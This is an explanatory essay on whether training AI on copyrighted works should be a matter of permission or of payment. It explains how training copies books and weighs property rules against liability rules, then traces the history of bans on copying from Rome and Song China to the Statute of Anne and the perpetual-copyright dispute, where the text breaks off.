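# Is training AI on copyrighted works a question of price? The history of bans on copying and the current legal dispute

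## What is copied in training, and what does it mean to ask about price?

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, music or video on request. To train one, developers gather a large collection of existing works and have the model predict or reconstruct them piece by piece, while software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Many of the works are books, articles, photographs and songs still under copyright, and developers have often used them without asking the owners. More than one hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026).

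Authors and publishers generally hold that developers need permission to train AI on copyrighted works. Developers generally answer that the law already lets them train without it. Some people on both sides instead treat the dispute as one about price, in which training may go ahead and the only question is how much developers owe, if anything. Whether that description fits depends partly on what developers copy and partly on the difference between a right to refuse and a right to payment.

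### What copyright covers

Copyright in a novel covers its expression, meaning the sentences and, to some degree, the characters and scenes as the author worked them out. It does not cover ideas, facts or style. Anyone may write a hard-boiled fantasy about a man who returns from Hell to Los Angeles, but reprinting Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, a novel with that premise, requires permission. In an interview for Dorrell's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann argued that a chatbot that repeats *New York Times* articles almost word for word shows that training captured the reporters' specific expression as well as the facts and the general newspaper style. That gives the newspaper a stronger case than many other plaintiffs have.

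The US Copyright Act gives a copyright owner exclusive rights, which let the owner forbid others from using a work in certain ways without permission. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) lists these as the rights to reproduce a work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare derivative works such as translations. Training mainly involves the reproduction right, which also covers altered versions that remain substantially similar to the original. Characters are a hard case because the law can protect Snoopy even in poses his creator never drew. The more abstract the protection, the more likely a model's output is to fall within it.

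Copyright does not give owners control over reading. Someone who borrows a novel from a library makes no copy, however much she learns from it, but software has to copy a novel to process it. So a developer who wants only grammar, facts and style, which copyright does not cover, still has to copy the protected sentences. That copying may still be lawful as fair use, a US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors.

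### One novel's path through training

Meta trained its Llama models on *Sandman Slim*, and Kadrey sued the company. Court records and the Copyright Office's survey of the industry show the steps such a book usually goes through.

The developer first has to get the text. It can buy the book, license it from the publisher, scrape it (download it from a website with automated tools) or take it from a pirate library. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted in its *Order on Fair Use* of June 2025 that the AI company Anthropic used two of these routes. It downloaded millions of books from pirate sites for free. It also bought printed books, tore off the bindings, scanned every page and kept the files in a "central library". Buying a printed book makes no copy, but scanning it does, and so does every download, whatever the source. A licensed developer also makes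 copies, but with the owner's consent. The Copyright Office cautioned that developers who describe their data as "publicly available" may mean only that it was on the internet. Books3, a collection that several developers have used, held 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

Next the developer prepares the file. Anthropic copied chosen works from its library, removed headers and page numbers, and turned the text into tokens, according to PPC Land's *Court finds fair use in AI training but rejects piracy defense*. Tokens are numbers that stand for words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Some developers delete duplicates at this stage. Others repeat the sources they value most, so a finished dataset can hold the same book several times. The Copyright Office considers each download, transfer between storage systems and change of format a reproduction of the work, even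 if the developer later deletes the files. Most people who sent the Office comments agreed or did not dispute this. The developer has therefore made several legally relevant copies of an unlicensed novel before training begins, and the current dispute is over whether the law excuses them.

During training, software feeds the dataset to the model in batches. Given the opening words of *Sandman Slim*, "I wake up on a", the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software compares these probabilities with the word Kadrey wrote, "pile", and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more likely in that context. It does this at every position in the batch and then moves on to other works. If the novel appears in the dataset more than once, or if the developer runs through the data again, the software makes the same adjustments again.

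The batches are temporary copies, and US law counts a copy only if it lasts for more than a "transitory duration". One appeals court ruled that a technician made a copy by loading software into memory long enough to diagnose errors. Another ruled that a buffer made no copy when it held each piece of a television programme for 1.2 seconds. Which precedent fits training depends on the hardware and software, and the answer may matter little when the developer has already made many lasting copies.

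The finished model is the most contested step. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a passage from its training data if its weights encode the passage, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces it in its output. Researchers infer memorisation from extraction, and they normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. The 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books, but it counted runs of only five words, and Cooper considers that figure invalid. Cooper does accept the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction.

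Lemley, who teaches law at Stanford, and Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, describe experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model generated nearly the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the original. The same procedure failed on Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The model produced the names of his characters, which were not in the prompt, but did not reproduce his sentences. Other books fall between these two results, and the model reproduces a passage from them only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

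Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude from this that some models contain copies of some works in the legal sense, and that no model they know of contains copies of everything in its training data. The first conclusion carries some extra weight because Lemley has represented Meta and other AI companies in these lawsuits. The second is less secure because a failed extraction does not prove that the text is absent, and extraction methods keep improving. Courts have also split. A Munich court found copies of song lyrics in the model behind ChatGPT, in a ruling now under appeal, while the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

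If the weights contain a copy, everyone who downloads the model makes another. If a user's prompt leads the model to reproduce a substantial part of a novel, that output is a new copy, whether or not the weights legally count as one.

These differences affect who has a claim. Preparing the data involves copying every book in the collection, including *Sandman Slim*. Far fewer books are copied in the weights or the output, and famous books are probably more likely to be among them, since repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely. A rule that gave rights only to the owners of memorised works would leave most authors with no right to refuse the use of their work or charge for it.

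### Property rules and liability rules

Suppose a legislature decides that novelists do have a claim against developers. It must still decide what kind of claim. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, treated these as two separate decisions. The state first settles who holds an entitlement, for instance whether one neighbour may make noise or the other may have silence. Then it chooses how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it from the holder in a voluntary deal, and the holder can veto the deal if the offer is too low. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without consent but must pay a value that the state determines. The holder's complaint that she would have asked for more makes no difference. (The state can also forbid a sale altogether, as it does when someone tries to sell himself into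 slavery.)

The same object can come under different rules for different purposes. To buy a house, a private buyer needs the owner's agreement, but a government using eminent domain (compulsory purchase) only has to pay. Similarly, a liability rule for AI training would still let a novelist turn down a film studio.

Calabresi and Melamed used an imaginary tract of land to explain the appeal of liability rules. A thousand people each own a parcel they value at $8,000, or $8 million in all. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay $100 each, or $10 million in all, to turn the land into a park. Everyone could gain from a sale. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, the total passes $10 million and the town gets no park. Under a liability rule, the state sets the price, so owners gain nothing by holding out.

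Training resembles the park in that it involves a very large number of owners. A language model that Google researchers described in 2022 had about 4 million books in its training data. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson, whom Lemley and Cooper cite, argues that each book contributes so little, and so uncertainly, to a model that the cost of arranging licences would make licensing infeasible. The holdout problem is weaker in training, because a developer can usually do without any one novel, while a park suffers if a parcel in the middle stays private. The better argument for a liability rule in training is therefore the cost of millions of small negotiations, and this argument weakens wherever one publisher or agency can license many works at once.

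Under liability rules, owners may receive less than their property is worth to them. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a landowner named Taney says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000. No official can tell whether he is bluffing or attached to the place, so the state pays an "objective" value and accepts that this will sometimes be too little. A novelist who objects to AI on principle is in Taney's position. Legal scholars have argued over property and liability rules ever since, and some maintain that property rules should be the default for property, as *Optional Law in Property* recounts.

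### Three regimes for the same book

Applied to training, the framework yields three regimes. Under free use, the developer holds the entitlement and may train on any work without asking or paying, except perhaps for the ordinary price of a copy. Under payment without permission, the owner holds the entitlement and a liability rule protects it. Lawmakers have used this regime before, including for recorded songs. Under permission first, the owner holds the entitlement and a property rule protects it.

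Suppose a novel is worth $1,000 to a developer and the official rate, where one exists, is $500. The novel's owner might accept any offer of $400 or more, or might refuse every offer.

| Regime | Owner who would accept $400 | Owner who would refuse any offer |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | Developer uses the novel; owner gets $0 | Developer uses the novel; owner gets $0 |
| Payment without permission | Developer uses the novel; owner gets $500 | Developer uses the novel; owner gets $500 |
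| Permission first | They agree on a price between $400 and $1,000 | Developer leaves the novel out; owner gets $0 |

For an owner willing to license her work, the regimes differ only in money, and requiring permission first is not always the best of them. If finding her and negotiating a contract costs $700, more than the $600 the two sides could gain from a deal, no deal happens and she gets nothing, although the official rate would have left both better off. But if the official had set the rate at $300, she would receive $100 less than she was willing to take and could not decline.

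An owner who does not want his book used gets what he wants only if the developer must ask his permission first. Doubling the rate to $1,000 does not help him. A rate of $5,000 would, because the developer would then drop the book, but an official rather than the owner would have made the decision.

### Four separate questions

Arguments about training often confuse four questions: whether copying is wrong, whether it is unlawful, who may refuse, and how much is owed. An answer to one rarely settles another. A judge who finds fair use has interpreted a statute, and the author may still have a moral complaint. Even if the judge finds infringement, the owner may not get the power to stop the use. Plaintiffs have asked US courts to order the destruction of models, and Lemley and Cooper see good reasons for judges to decline. If a court awards only money and lets the use continue, the result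 is close to a liability rule. A right to refuse also doesn't imply a high price. Researchers at Cornell trained an image model on about 70 million pictures whose owners had released them under Creative Commons licences, which let others use a work free of charge on stated conditions.

Calling AI training a question of price implies that no copyright owner may refuse this use of their work. The payment could still be anything from nothing to a sum large enough to change how developers choose their data. People can accept this framing whether or not they think unlicensed training is wrong. Someone who thinks it wrong might accept a set payment as the best remedy available, and someone who thinks it harmless might still favour payment to keep novelists writing. The framing is accurate for an owner who would take $400, because she is already arguing about the amount. But an owner who would refuse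 any offer loses the right to refuse as soon as a legislature adopts the framing, even if it has not yet set a payment.

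## Did societies before printing forbid copying?

Some people argue from history that owners should lose the right to refuse. They say that rulers began to forbid copying only a few centuries ago, and at first only for particular books and printers, so no general moral rule forbids it. Ancient sources can be misleading about whether earlier societies forbade copying, because a poet who complained of theft often had a different grievance from a modern publisher's.

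### Rome

Rome had detailed civil law, a book trade and writers who complained about thieves, but it had no law against copying a book. Selle explains in *Open Content?* that a Roman publisher's only advantage was having the manuscript first. Once a book was on the market, anyone could copy and sell it. The Latin phrase for publishing a work meant "make public property". Ancient literature spread and survived largely because private readers copied it.

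Roman lawyers saw the value of a book in the physical object. The jurist Gaius held that if a man writes a poem on someone else's parchment, the owner of the parchment owns the result, even if the letters are gold. If the owner demands it back, the writer can at most insist on the cost of the writing, which Selle takes to mean the letters and not the thoughts they express. Officials who put on plays bought comedies from playwrights, but the playwright had to sell the manuscript itself because Roman law recognised no separate right to perform the play.

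The most famous Roman complaint is the poet Martial's accusation that a man named Fidentinus recited his poems as if Fidentinus had written them. Martial called him a *plagiarius*, a stealer of slaves. According to *Plagiarism and Poetic Identity in Martial* (Seo, 2009), he was the first classical poet to use the word for literary theft. In the same epigram, Martial describes his published poems as slaves he has set free. By this comparison, Fidentinus does wrong by claiming the poems as his own, but someone who only circulated them would do no wrong. Martial did think of his books as goods that people could buy or steal, as Seo argues. But the only remedy he hoped for was to shame the culprit, and he may have invented Fidentinus.

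One ancient story does include a punishment. The architect Vitruvius wrote that the scholar Aristophanes of Byzantium exposed all but one of the poets in a contest as plagiarists, and that King Ptolemy had them tried for theft. Selle doubts the story. He also points out that Vitruvius urged his readers to punish plagiarists, which would hardly have been necessary if Roman law already punished them.

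Historians disagree about how much custom made up for the missing law. De la Durantaye (2006), in *Ruhm und Ehre* ("Fame and Honour"), argues that Romans felt bound by social norms that protected authors, and generally followed them. In her view, these norms covered what moral rights cover today, chiefly an author's right to be named and to object to distortion. She finds no Roman equivalent of the right to exploit a work commercially, but she thinks this lack harmed authors less than it might seem to have, because probably fewer than half of them had to live by their writing. Of 206 known authors from the first century AD, at least 99 belonged to the two highest social orders, and poorer writers looked to patrons. In an abstract reproduced in Legal History Blog's *de la Durantaye on the Origins of Protection of Literary Authorship* (2007), she lists unauthorised publications alongside plagiarised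 and corrupt ones, so the norms may have covered some copying too.

Selle is more sceptical. He finds that accusations of plagiarism usually came from the victim or an enemy, and describes the norm as a code of honour among writers rather than a general moral rule. Pliny the Elder complained that respected authors had copied their predecessors word for word without naming them. Yet he treated acknowledgement as a matter of good character, and he excused poets such as Virgil, who borrowed to compete. On either account, a bookseller who copied Martial's published poems and sold them under Martial's name broke no law, and probably no strong custom.

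Selle's explanation for the lack of a Roman ban on copying is partly economic. Copying by hand was so slow that publishing made little profit, and a rival could produce an equally good copy at almost the same cost. A ban would have protected very little, and nobody could have enforced it. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that Romans had considered a ban and rejected it.

Legal scholars looking for an ancient exception often cite Sybaris, a Greek city in southern Italy that supposedly granted cooks a monopoly on new dishes. *Authorship & Ownership* (Edmonston, 2018) traces the report to Athenaeus, who was repeating the earlier writer Phylarchus. This is weak evidence that the law existed, and it would have concerned cooking, not texts.

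### Ireland

The best-known early ruling on copying a book comes from Ireland. According to the Royal Irish Academy's *The Cathach*, St Columba copied a book belonging to St Finnian without permission, and the two men disputed who owned the copy. King Diarmait gave it to Finnian, ruling, "To every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy." Columba refused to accept this, and the quarrel led to a battle in 561. Two years later he left for the Scottish island of Iona.

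Tradition identifies Columba's copy as a psalter called the Cathach. Its script dates it to the late sixth or early seventh century, roughly when Columba lived, but modern scholars doubt that he wrote it. The story of how he made it comes from Manus O'Donnell's life of Columba, who was the patron saint of O'Donnell's kin group. O'Donnell wrote it in the early sixteenth century, almost a thousand years after the supposed judgment and more than fifty years after printers began working in Europe.

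Sengoidelc's *La cach mboin a boinín*, an entry on a website about Old Irish, calls the case "probably fictitious" and notes that the saying about the cow and calf also occurs in another Irish tale, unrelated to books. A storyteller could easily have applied a familiar maxim about livestock to a manuscript.

Even if Diarmait did give this judgment, it protected the owner of a book, not its author. Finnian had not written the psalms, but he owned the volume Columba copied, and the king awarded him the copy as a farmer would be awarded his cow's calf. An author who had sold or given away the only manuscript would have gained nothing from the ruling.

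### China

In China some bans on copying are older than printing. Alford, in *Don't Stop Thinking About... Yesterday*, mentions concern under the Han dynasty, which ended in AD 220, with stopping unauthorised copies of the Confucian classics. Historians date the invention of woodblock printing to between 590 and 650. The first substantial effort to regulate reprinting came in 835, when a Tang emperor forbade private individuals to reproduce calendars and almanacs, which printers in the south-west were producing in great numbers. The emperor claimed to link human affairs with the heavens, so he wanted his own astronomers to control any publication about time and the stars. The Tang later extended the ban to state legal pronouncements and official histories.

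The Song dynasty (960–1279) went further. In 1009 the emperor ordered private printers to submit works to local officials for review before publication. A printer who skipped the review could receive a hundred blows with heavy bamboo and lose his printing blocks, even if the book was harmless. Anyone who reproduced astronomical charts without authority faced exile 3,000 *li* (well over a thousand kilometres) from home.

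Some printers tried to use this system for their own benefit. A twelfth-century history from Sichuan carried a notice that the family of Secretary Cheng had printed it and registered it with the government, ending with "No one is permitted to reprint it." It looks much like a modern copyright page. The Chinese legal scholar Zheng Chengsi, writing with Michael Pendleton, held that copyright emerged with the invention of printing, in China as elsewhere.

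Alford disagrees. The Song laws that punished people for reproducing the classics did not forbid or penalize the pirating of ordinary books. Some printers asked local officials for help against rivals, but Alford finds these efforts scattered, and they may have succeeded only because printers and officials were often the same people. When officials did object to pirated editions, they tended to worry about errors in the classics or disorder among local merchants. Alford concludes that the rules were part of a system for controlling ideas and had little to do with property. *Alien to Copyright?* (Shao, 2005) reconsiders the same episodes and identifies another part of Alford's argument, the central place of the past in Chinese cultural life. Alford opens his essay with Confucius's remark that he transmits rather than creates.

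Much of this dispute depends on the definition of copyright. Song China had something like it if the term means that a private printer could sometimes get an official to stop a rival, but not if it means a general right with a known remedy. Alford himself notes that in Europe, too, bans on unauthorised copying began with rulers who wanted to keep printers away from heterodox books, so early censorship does not rule out later copyright. China lacked the later European idea that authors hold a property interest in their work that they can defend even against the state. On either definition, Chinese rulers forbade copying long before European printing began. But the bans with real penalties protected the state, and the Cheng family's notice had no clear basis in law.

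### Rabbinic bans on reprinting

Jewish law is a better comparison because the same legal tradition was in force before and after printing arrived. Netanel (2016), in *From Maimonides to Microsoft*, finds that before printing, Jewish law gave authors and scribes no exclusive right in their manuscripts. It generally encouraged people to copy and share works of learning and prayer.

Printing changed this within a few generations. A publisher now had to pay for a whole edition before selling a copy, and a rival could reprint the book and undercut him. In 1518 a rabbinic court in Rome forbade anyone to reprint three Hebrew grammar books without permission from their author or publisher. The ten-year ban is the earliest known of its kind under Jewish law. Netanel argues that the rabbis borrowed its form from the privileges that popes, kings and cities were already granting to printers.

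A larger dispute followed in 1550 over the *Mishneh Torah*, the code of Jewish law by Moses Maimonides. Rabbi Meir Katzenellenbogen of Padua published an edition, and a Christian printer, Marc Antonio Giustiniani, quickly published another for one gold coin less. The website Jewish Law recounts that Rabbi Moses Isserles of Kraków placed a ban on anyone who bought the cheaper edition. A ban on buyers made sense because a Polish rabbi had little power over a Christian printer in Italy. Giustiniani complained to the papal authorities, which contributed to a papal order to confiscate and burn the Talmud.

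Isserles relied on an old rule called *hasagat gvul*. In Deuteronomy the phrase refers to moving a neighbour's boundary markers, and so taking some of his land. Later rabbis extended it to wrongful competition that ruins another person's livelihood. In the Talmud this covered artisans who competed in the same local market, so Isserles had to stretch the rule somewhat to apply it to books that crossed borders. The ban protected the publisher's investment rather than the author, Maimonides, who had been dead for more than three centuries.

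The rule is ancient, but for most of its history it had no connection with books, so its age is little evidence of how old bans on copying are. A student who copied out the *Mishneh Torah* for himself did not compete with anyone. The rabbis could also refuse to apply the rule when it would do harm. In 1716 the rabbis of Amsterdam stopped granting reprinting bans for prayer books, because monopolies would hurt other printers and a public that could buy such books cheaply. Many rabbinic scholars still hold that Jewish law recognises property only in land and material things. Joseph Saul Nathanson, rabbi of Lemberg, ruled in 1860 that authors own their works, but Austria had passed a statute to much the same effect fourteen years earlier.

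### Songs, dances and designs

Some of the best evidence against the argument from history comes from people who had no books. In *Primitive Society*, the American anthropologist Robert Lowie (1920) wrote that "the notion of patents or copyrights is well-developed" among peoples whom his contemporaries considered the simplest. He devoted an article to the subject in 1928.

Some societies without printing presses or statutes restricted who could sing a song. Among the Andaman Islanders, hunters in the Bay of Bengal, friends and neighbours could freely use one another's cooking pots and other utensils. But when a man composed a song for a tribal gathering and the audience liked it, he might sing it again by request at smaller gatherings, and no one else dared to sing it, however popular it became. Among the Kai of New Guinea, no one could sing a poet's song without his consent, for which he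 usually charged a fee.

The Nootka of British Columbia, now known as the Nuu-chah-nulth, had an especially long list of such rights. Families owned songs (including lullabies), dances, carvings for totem poles, and names for people, houses, canoes and harpoons. Many of these rights, called *topati*, passed from father to eldest son. In one ritual, only a man who had inherited the right could play the wolf that limped and howled in a certain way.

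On the Great Plains, men claimed rights to dances and medicines that spirits showed them in visions. They could sell these rights, and even close relatives had to pay. Lowie knew of a Crow who bought from his own mother the right to use a ceremonial paint. If a medicine combined a rabbit foot and an eagle feather, the buyer could take the seller's or find his own, because he was paying for the right to use that combination, with its songs and duties. People could make a replica without buying the right, but they could not use it in a ceremony.

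Most of these rules concerned performance. The Andaman ban makes sense only if other people already knew the song well enough to sing it, and nothing in Lowie's account suggests that learning it was considered wrong. Still, people who cannot write a song down reproduce it by singing, so a ban on singing limits copying in practice. It also closely resembles copyright's modern public performance right. The Kai had a clearer ban on copying, since they allowed no one to copy certain carvings without special permission.

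Some customs gave the owner no veto. A young Kai man who took the same name as an older man gave the older man a present to appease him. This is closer to a rule that lets people copy without permission if they pay, except that custom, not an official, set the amount.

Lowie's evidence needs some care because he was arguing against the theory that early societies held everything in common, which gave him reason to stress ownership wherever he found it. He also took many examples from other people's fieldwork, and "copyright" was his word for customs tied to magic, rank and inheritance. These problems don't explain why similar rules existed among peoples thousands of kilometres apart, and the distance makes it unlikely that they all learned the rules from European law. But the reports cannot show how old the customs were, because these societies left no written records.

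### Four kinds of old rule

These rules forbade four different things, and only one of them was making a copy as such.

| What the rule forbade | Examples | How old and how common |
|---|---|---|
| False attribution | Reciting Martial's poems as one's own | Old in Greece and Rome, mostly a matter of honour |
| Revealing secrets | Koryak incantations; Chinese medicine recipes | Found in very different societies; often no formal law |
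| Performing or using without entitlement | Andaman and Kai songs; Nootka dances; Crow medicines | Widespread in societies without writing; age uncertain |
| Making copies | Han classics; Tang almanacs; Kai carvings; Hebrew books after 1518 | Rare before printing, and usually limited to particular works or designs |

Complaints about false attribution go back at least to Theognis, a Greek poet of the sixth century BC. Selle credits him with the first comparison between plagiarism and theft. A rule against false attribution limits what a copyist may claim about a work but still allows him to copy it.

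Secrecy protected a different interest. Among the Koryak of Siberia, elderly women owned magic formulas and charged for chanting them. People believed that a formula lost its power if its owner divulged it, and a woman who sold one had to give it up entirely. In China, the makers of a celebrated line of medicines guarded their process by employing only relatives or eunuchs. Once a secret was out, its owner had lost most of what the rule protected, whereas the author of a published book wants people to read it.

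Rules about performance are the strongest evidence against the argument from history. In places that copyright law had never reached, they let composers and families refuse others permission to perform a work, sometimes one as small as a lullaby. Exclusive rights in creative work therefore did not begin with the Venetian printing privileges or Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710.

The claim that nobody forbade copying before printing is false, as the Kai carvings show, but it holds up better for written works. Before printing, neither Roman nor Jewish law gave authors a general right to stop people from copying their published books. The Irish story is too late and too doubtful to count against this, and the Han concern with the classics served the state.

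AI training falls mostly under the rarest kind of rule, the ban on copying itself. A developer that copies a published novel into a dataset does not put another name on it, reveal a secret or perform it in public. The older and more widespread rules against those acts apply more naturally to what a model produces. If a model sang a composer's song to millions of users, an Andaman Islander would have considered that an offence, even if no one had objected to training the model on the song.

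## How did exclusive rights to copy arise and grow?

The bans on copying that led to modern copyright began in Venice in the late fifteenth century. Venice, and later other governments, granted printing privileges. Each privilege gave one person the sole right to print a work, or to print at all, for some years.

### Venetian privileges

In 1469 Venice gave the German printer Johannes of Speyer a five-year monopoly on all printing in the city and its territories, the earliest known printing privilege from a European government. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469*, compares it to a patent. Venice had granted similar monopolies since the fourteenth century to immigrants who brought new skills, and its councillors saw printing as another craft worth attracting. Johannes died within months, and the councillors let the monopoly lapse. They granted no more printing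 privileges for seventeen years. At least fifty printers worked in the city between 1469 and 1480.

Competition ruined many printers. Printing 930 copies of a Bible in 1478 cost about 450 to 500 ducats in paper and labour, when a typesetter might earn 50 or 60 ducats a year. Printers who had tied up that much money in one edition wanted to keep rivals from printing the same title.

In 1486 the councillors granted the first known privilege to an author, the scholar Marcantonio Sabellico, for his history of Venice. He could choose his printer, and anyone else who published the book faced a fine of 500 ducats. As Kostylo explains in *Commentary on Marcantonio Sabellico's privilege (1486)*, this was a favour to a writer who had enhanced the city's reputation, and one of the councillors who signed it was his friend. It did not give authors in general ownership of their works. Later applicants,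 whether authors or printers, mostly cited their costs. But in 1492 Pietro Francesco of Ravenna, who had written a book on memory, also objected to others reaping "the fruits of his labours and vigils". Venice granted 254 privileges over the next 34 years, 49 of them to authors. Most books never had one, and in Paris privileges covered only about 5% of the books published between 1505 and 1526.

Large printing firms soon began to hoard privileges. In 1502 one printer asked for the sole right to print all the works of Thomas Aquinas and several other dead authors, even though other publishers already had claims on them. By 1517 the Venetian Senate complained that monopolies were driving printers out of the city, according to Kostylo's *Commentary on the Venetian Senate's first Decree on Press Affairs* (2008). The Senate cancelled every existing privilege, limited future ones to "new books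 and works", and required a two-thirds vote for each. Printers then made small changes to old books and called them new. One editor boasted of correcting a Roman history in five thousand places. Amendments in 1534 and 1537 limited privileges to ten years, and the 1537 amendment also introduced controls on prices and quality. Anyone could still translate or abridge a protected book.

Authors gained a much broader power in 1545, when Venice's Council of Ten forbade printers to publish a book without written permission from the author or the author's heirs. A printer who disobeyed faced a fine of one ducat and a month in prison for each book, and officials burned the copies. Some historians call this the first European law made specifically for authors. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on the Venetian Decree of 1545 regulating author/printer relations*, is more cautious. The poet Pietro Bembo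 may have prompted the decree by complaining about a printer who had published his youthful love letters, but Kostylo thinks its main purpose was to help censors find out who had written heretical books. The decree let any author refuse publication, and it set no price at which a printer could publish without permission.

### The Stationers' Company

In England a trade guild controlled the right to copy. In 1557 Queen Mary granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers, bookbinders and booksellers. Only its members, or people with a royal licence, could print in England. A member who wanted to publish a book got the company's permission and entered the title in its register, and after that no other member could print it. The right had no time limit, and its owner could sell it or leave it to his heirs under company rules. Authors could not hold it because they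 did not belong to the company.

The charter's preamble blamed printers for spreading heresy and sedition. Some historians infer that Mary gave the stationers a monopoly in return for policing the press. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, doubts that it was such a simple exchange. The stationers had first asked for a charter in 1542, under Henry VIII. When the Protestant Elizabeth came to the throne, she renewed Mary's charter almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine. Of roughly 1,600 entries in the stationers' register between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty record an official licence. The Crown did most of its censoring through treason laws and royal proclamations, while the stationers mainly wanted to protect their trade.

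Parliament tied censorship more closely to the stationers' rights in the Licensing Act of 1662, which banned publication without an official licence and confirmed the stationers' rights in the books on their register. In 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew the Act. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) traces the refusal mainly to commercial complaints, especially about the Stationers' Company's monopoly on classical authors. The philosopher John Locke, who was advising one of the members involved, thought it reasonable to end a publisher's property in a book 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing. For the next fifteen years no statute stopped anyone in England from reprinting a book, although royal patents still covered some works.

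### The Statute of Anne

In December 1709, leading stationers petitioned the Commons for a new law, saying that unauthorised reprinting was ruining the owners of books and discouraging writers. The first draft of the bill described a book as its author's "undoubted Property" and set no time limit. Parliament removed that description and added a limit. *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (Deazley, 2008) recounts how the bill for "securing" property became an Act "for the Encouragement of Learning", the world's first copyright statute.

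The Act let whoever owned the rights to a book already in print keep them for 21 years from April 1710. Rights to a new book lasted 14 years from publication, then returned to the author, if still alive, for another 14. Anyone, not only members of the company, could now own these rights, but an owner had to register a book before publication to enforce the penalties.

Project Gutenberg's *The Statute of Anne* (2010) reproduces the text that set those penalties. A pirate had to pay a penny for every sheet found in his possession and hand over the books to the owner, who had to turn them into waste paper. The fine for a thousand copies of a twenty-sheet book was 20,000 pence, or about £83. Half went to the Crown and half to whoever brought the lawsuit. The ban covered printing, reprinting, importing and knowingly selling a book without the owner's consent. The Act did not mention copying by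 hand, translating, abridging or performing.

It did regulate book prices. Anyone who thought a book too expensive could complain to one of several officials, including the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Lord Chancellor, senior judges and the heads of universities. The official could summon the bookseller, ask why the book cost so much and set a lower price. A bookseller who then charged more than that owed £5 for every copy sold.

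This clause shows that the first copyright legislators did not trust owners to set prices alone. It is weaker evidence for replacing permission with payment, because it controlled what readers paid for a copy but still let owners refuse to let rival printers make their own. Under a compulsory licence, such as the royalty scheme that British reformers debated in 1878, the law grants that permission at a set rate. The price clause also seems to have had little effect. Seville, in *The Statute of Anne*, calls the procedure cumbersome and considers the Act's requirement to give nine copies of each book to libraries far more important in practice. Parliament repealed the price clause in 1739.

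Historians still disagree about the purpose of the Act. Seville quotes one who thinks Parliament meant to break the stationers' monopoly and another who thinks it wrote their old customs into law with a time limit. A third sees the Act as chiefly a law for the book trade. Deazley sees it as a bargain in which Parliament offered authors and booksellers a temporary right so that the public would get more useful books. The second fourteen-year term is the best evidence that Parliament also cared about authors for their own sake. A single term of 28 years would usually have benefited the bookseller who had bought the rights, but the House of Lords returned the right to the author after the first fourteen years.

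### The battle over perpetual copyright

When the statutory terms began to run out, London booksellers argued that their rights did not depend on the Act. They said that authors had always had a perpetual right to their works under the common law, the law that judges develop case by case, and had sold that right to the booksellers. Scottish printers disagreed and reprinted the older books. In the 1760s one of them, Alexander Donaldson, opened a shop in London and advertised books at 30 to 50% below the usual London prices.

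The decisive cases concerned *The Seasons*, a popular poem by James Thomson, who had died in 1748. Andrew Millar, a London bookseller who owned the rights, sued the printer Robert Taylor for selling a thousand copies of Donaldson's edition. The statutory term had expired, so Millar could win only if a common-law right existed. In 1769 the Court of King's Bench ruled for him three to one, as Deazley (2008) describes in *Commentary on Millar v. Taylor (1769)*.

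Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, argued that an author deserved the profits of his own "Ingenuity and Labour" and should decide whether to publish, when, in what form and through whom. Everyone agreed that authors had this control over an unpublished manuscript. Mansfield said the same reasons applied after publication, because a pirate could take the author's profit as soon as the book came out. A pirate could also go on printing errors the author wanted to correct, or opinions he had come to regret. Mansfield's colleague Aston argued more broadly that people own their labour, and that taking its results by force or fraud violates reason and justice.

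Justice Yates accepted that authors deserved a reward but denied that it should last forever. John Harrison had reportedly spent twenty years on his timepiece, yet the law gave an inventor only a temporary patent. Yates saw no reason to treat an author better, and thought 28 years was enough. He also warned that the owner of a perpetual right could charge any price or keep a book out of print.

A Scottish court rejected common-law copyright in 1773, as Deazley (2008) notes in *Commentary on Hinton v. Donaldson (1773)*. England and Scotland now had opposite rules for the same books. Another London bookseller, Thomas Becket, had obtained a permanent court order against Donaldson over *The Seasons*. Donaldson appealed to the House of Lords, which heard the case in February 1774.

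Tallmo reproduces a record of the debate in *Donaldson v. Beckett*. Alexander Wedderburn, for the booksellers, said that a reader who bought a book acquired paper and print but no right to multiply copies. He compared an author with the maker of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. The maker recovered his costs when he sold one orrery, but someone who printed 5,000 books might have to sell them all to recover his. John Dalrymple, for Donaldson, pointed to the Statute of Anne, which gave authors fourteen years "and no longer". If authors had already owned their works for ever, he argued, the Act had taken property from the people it was supposed to encourage.

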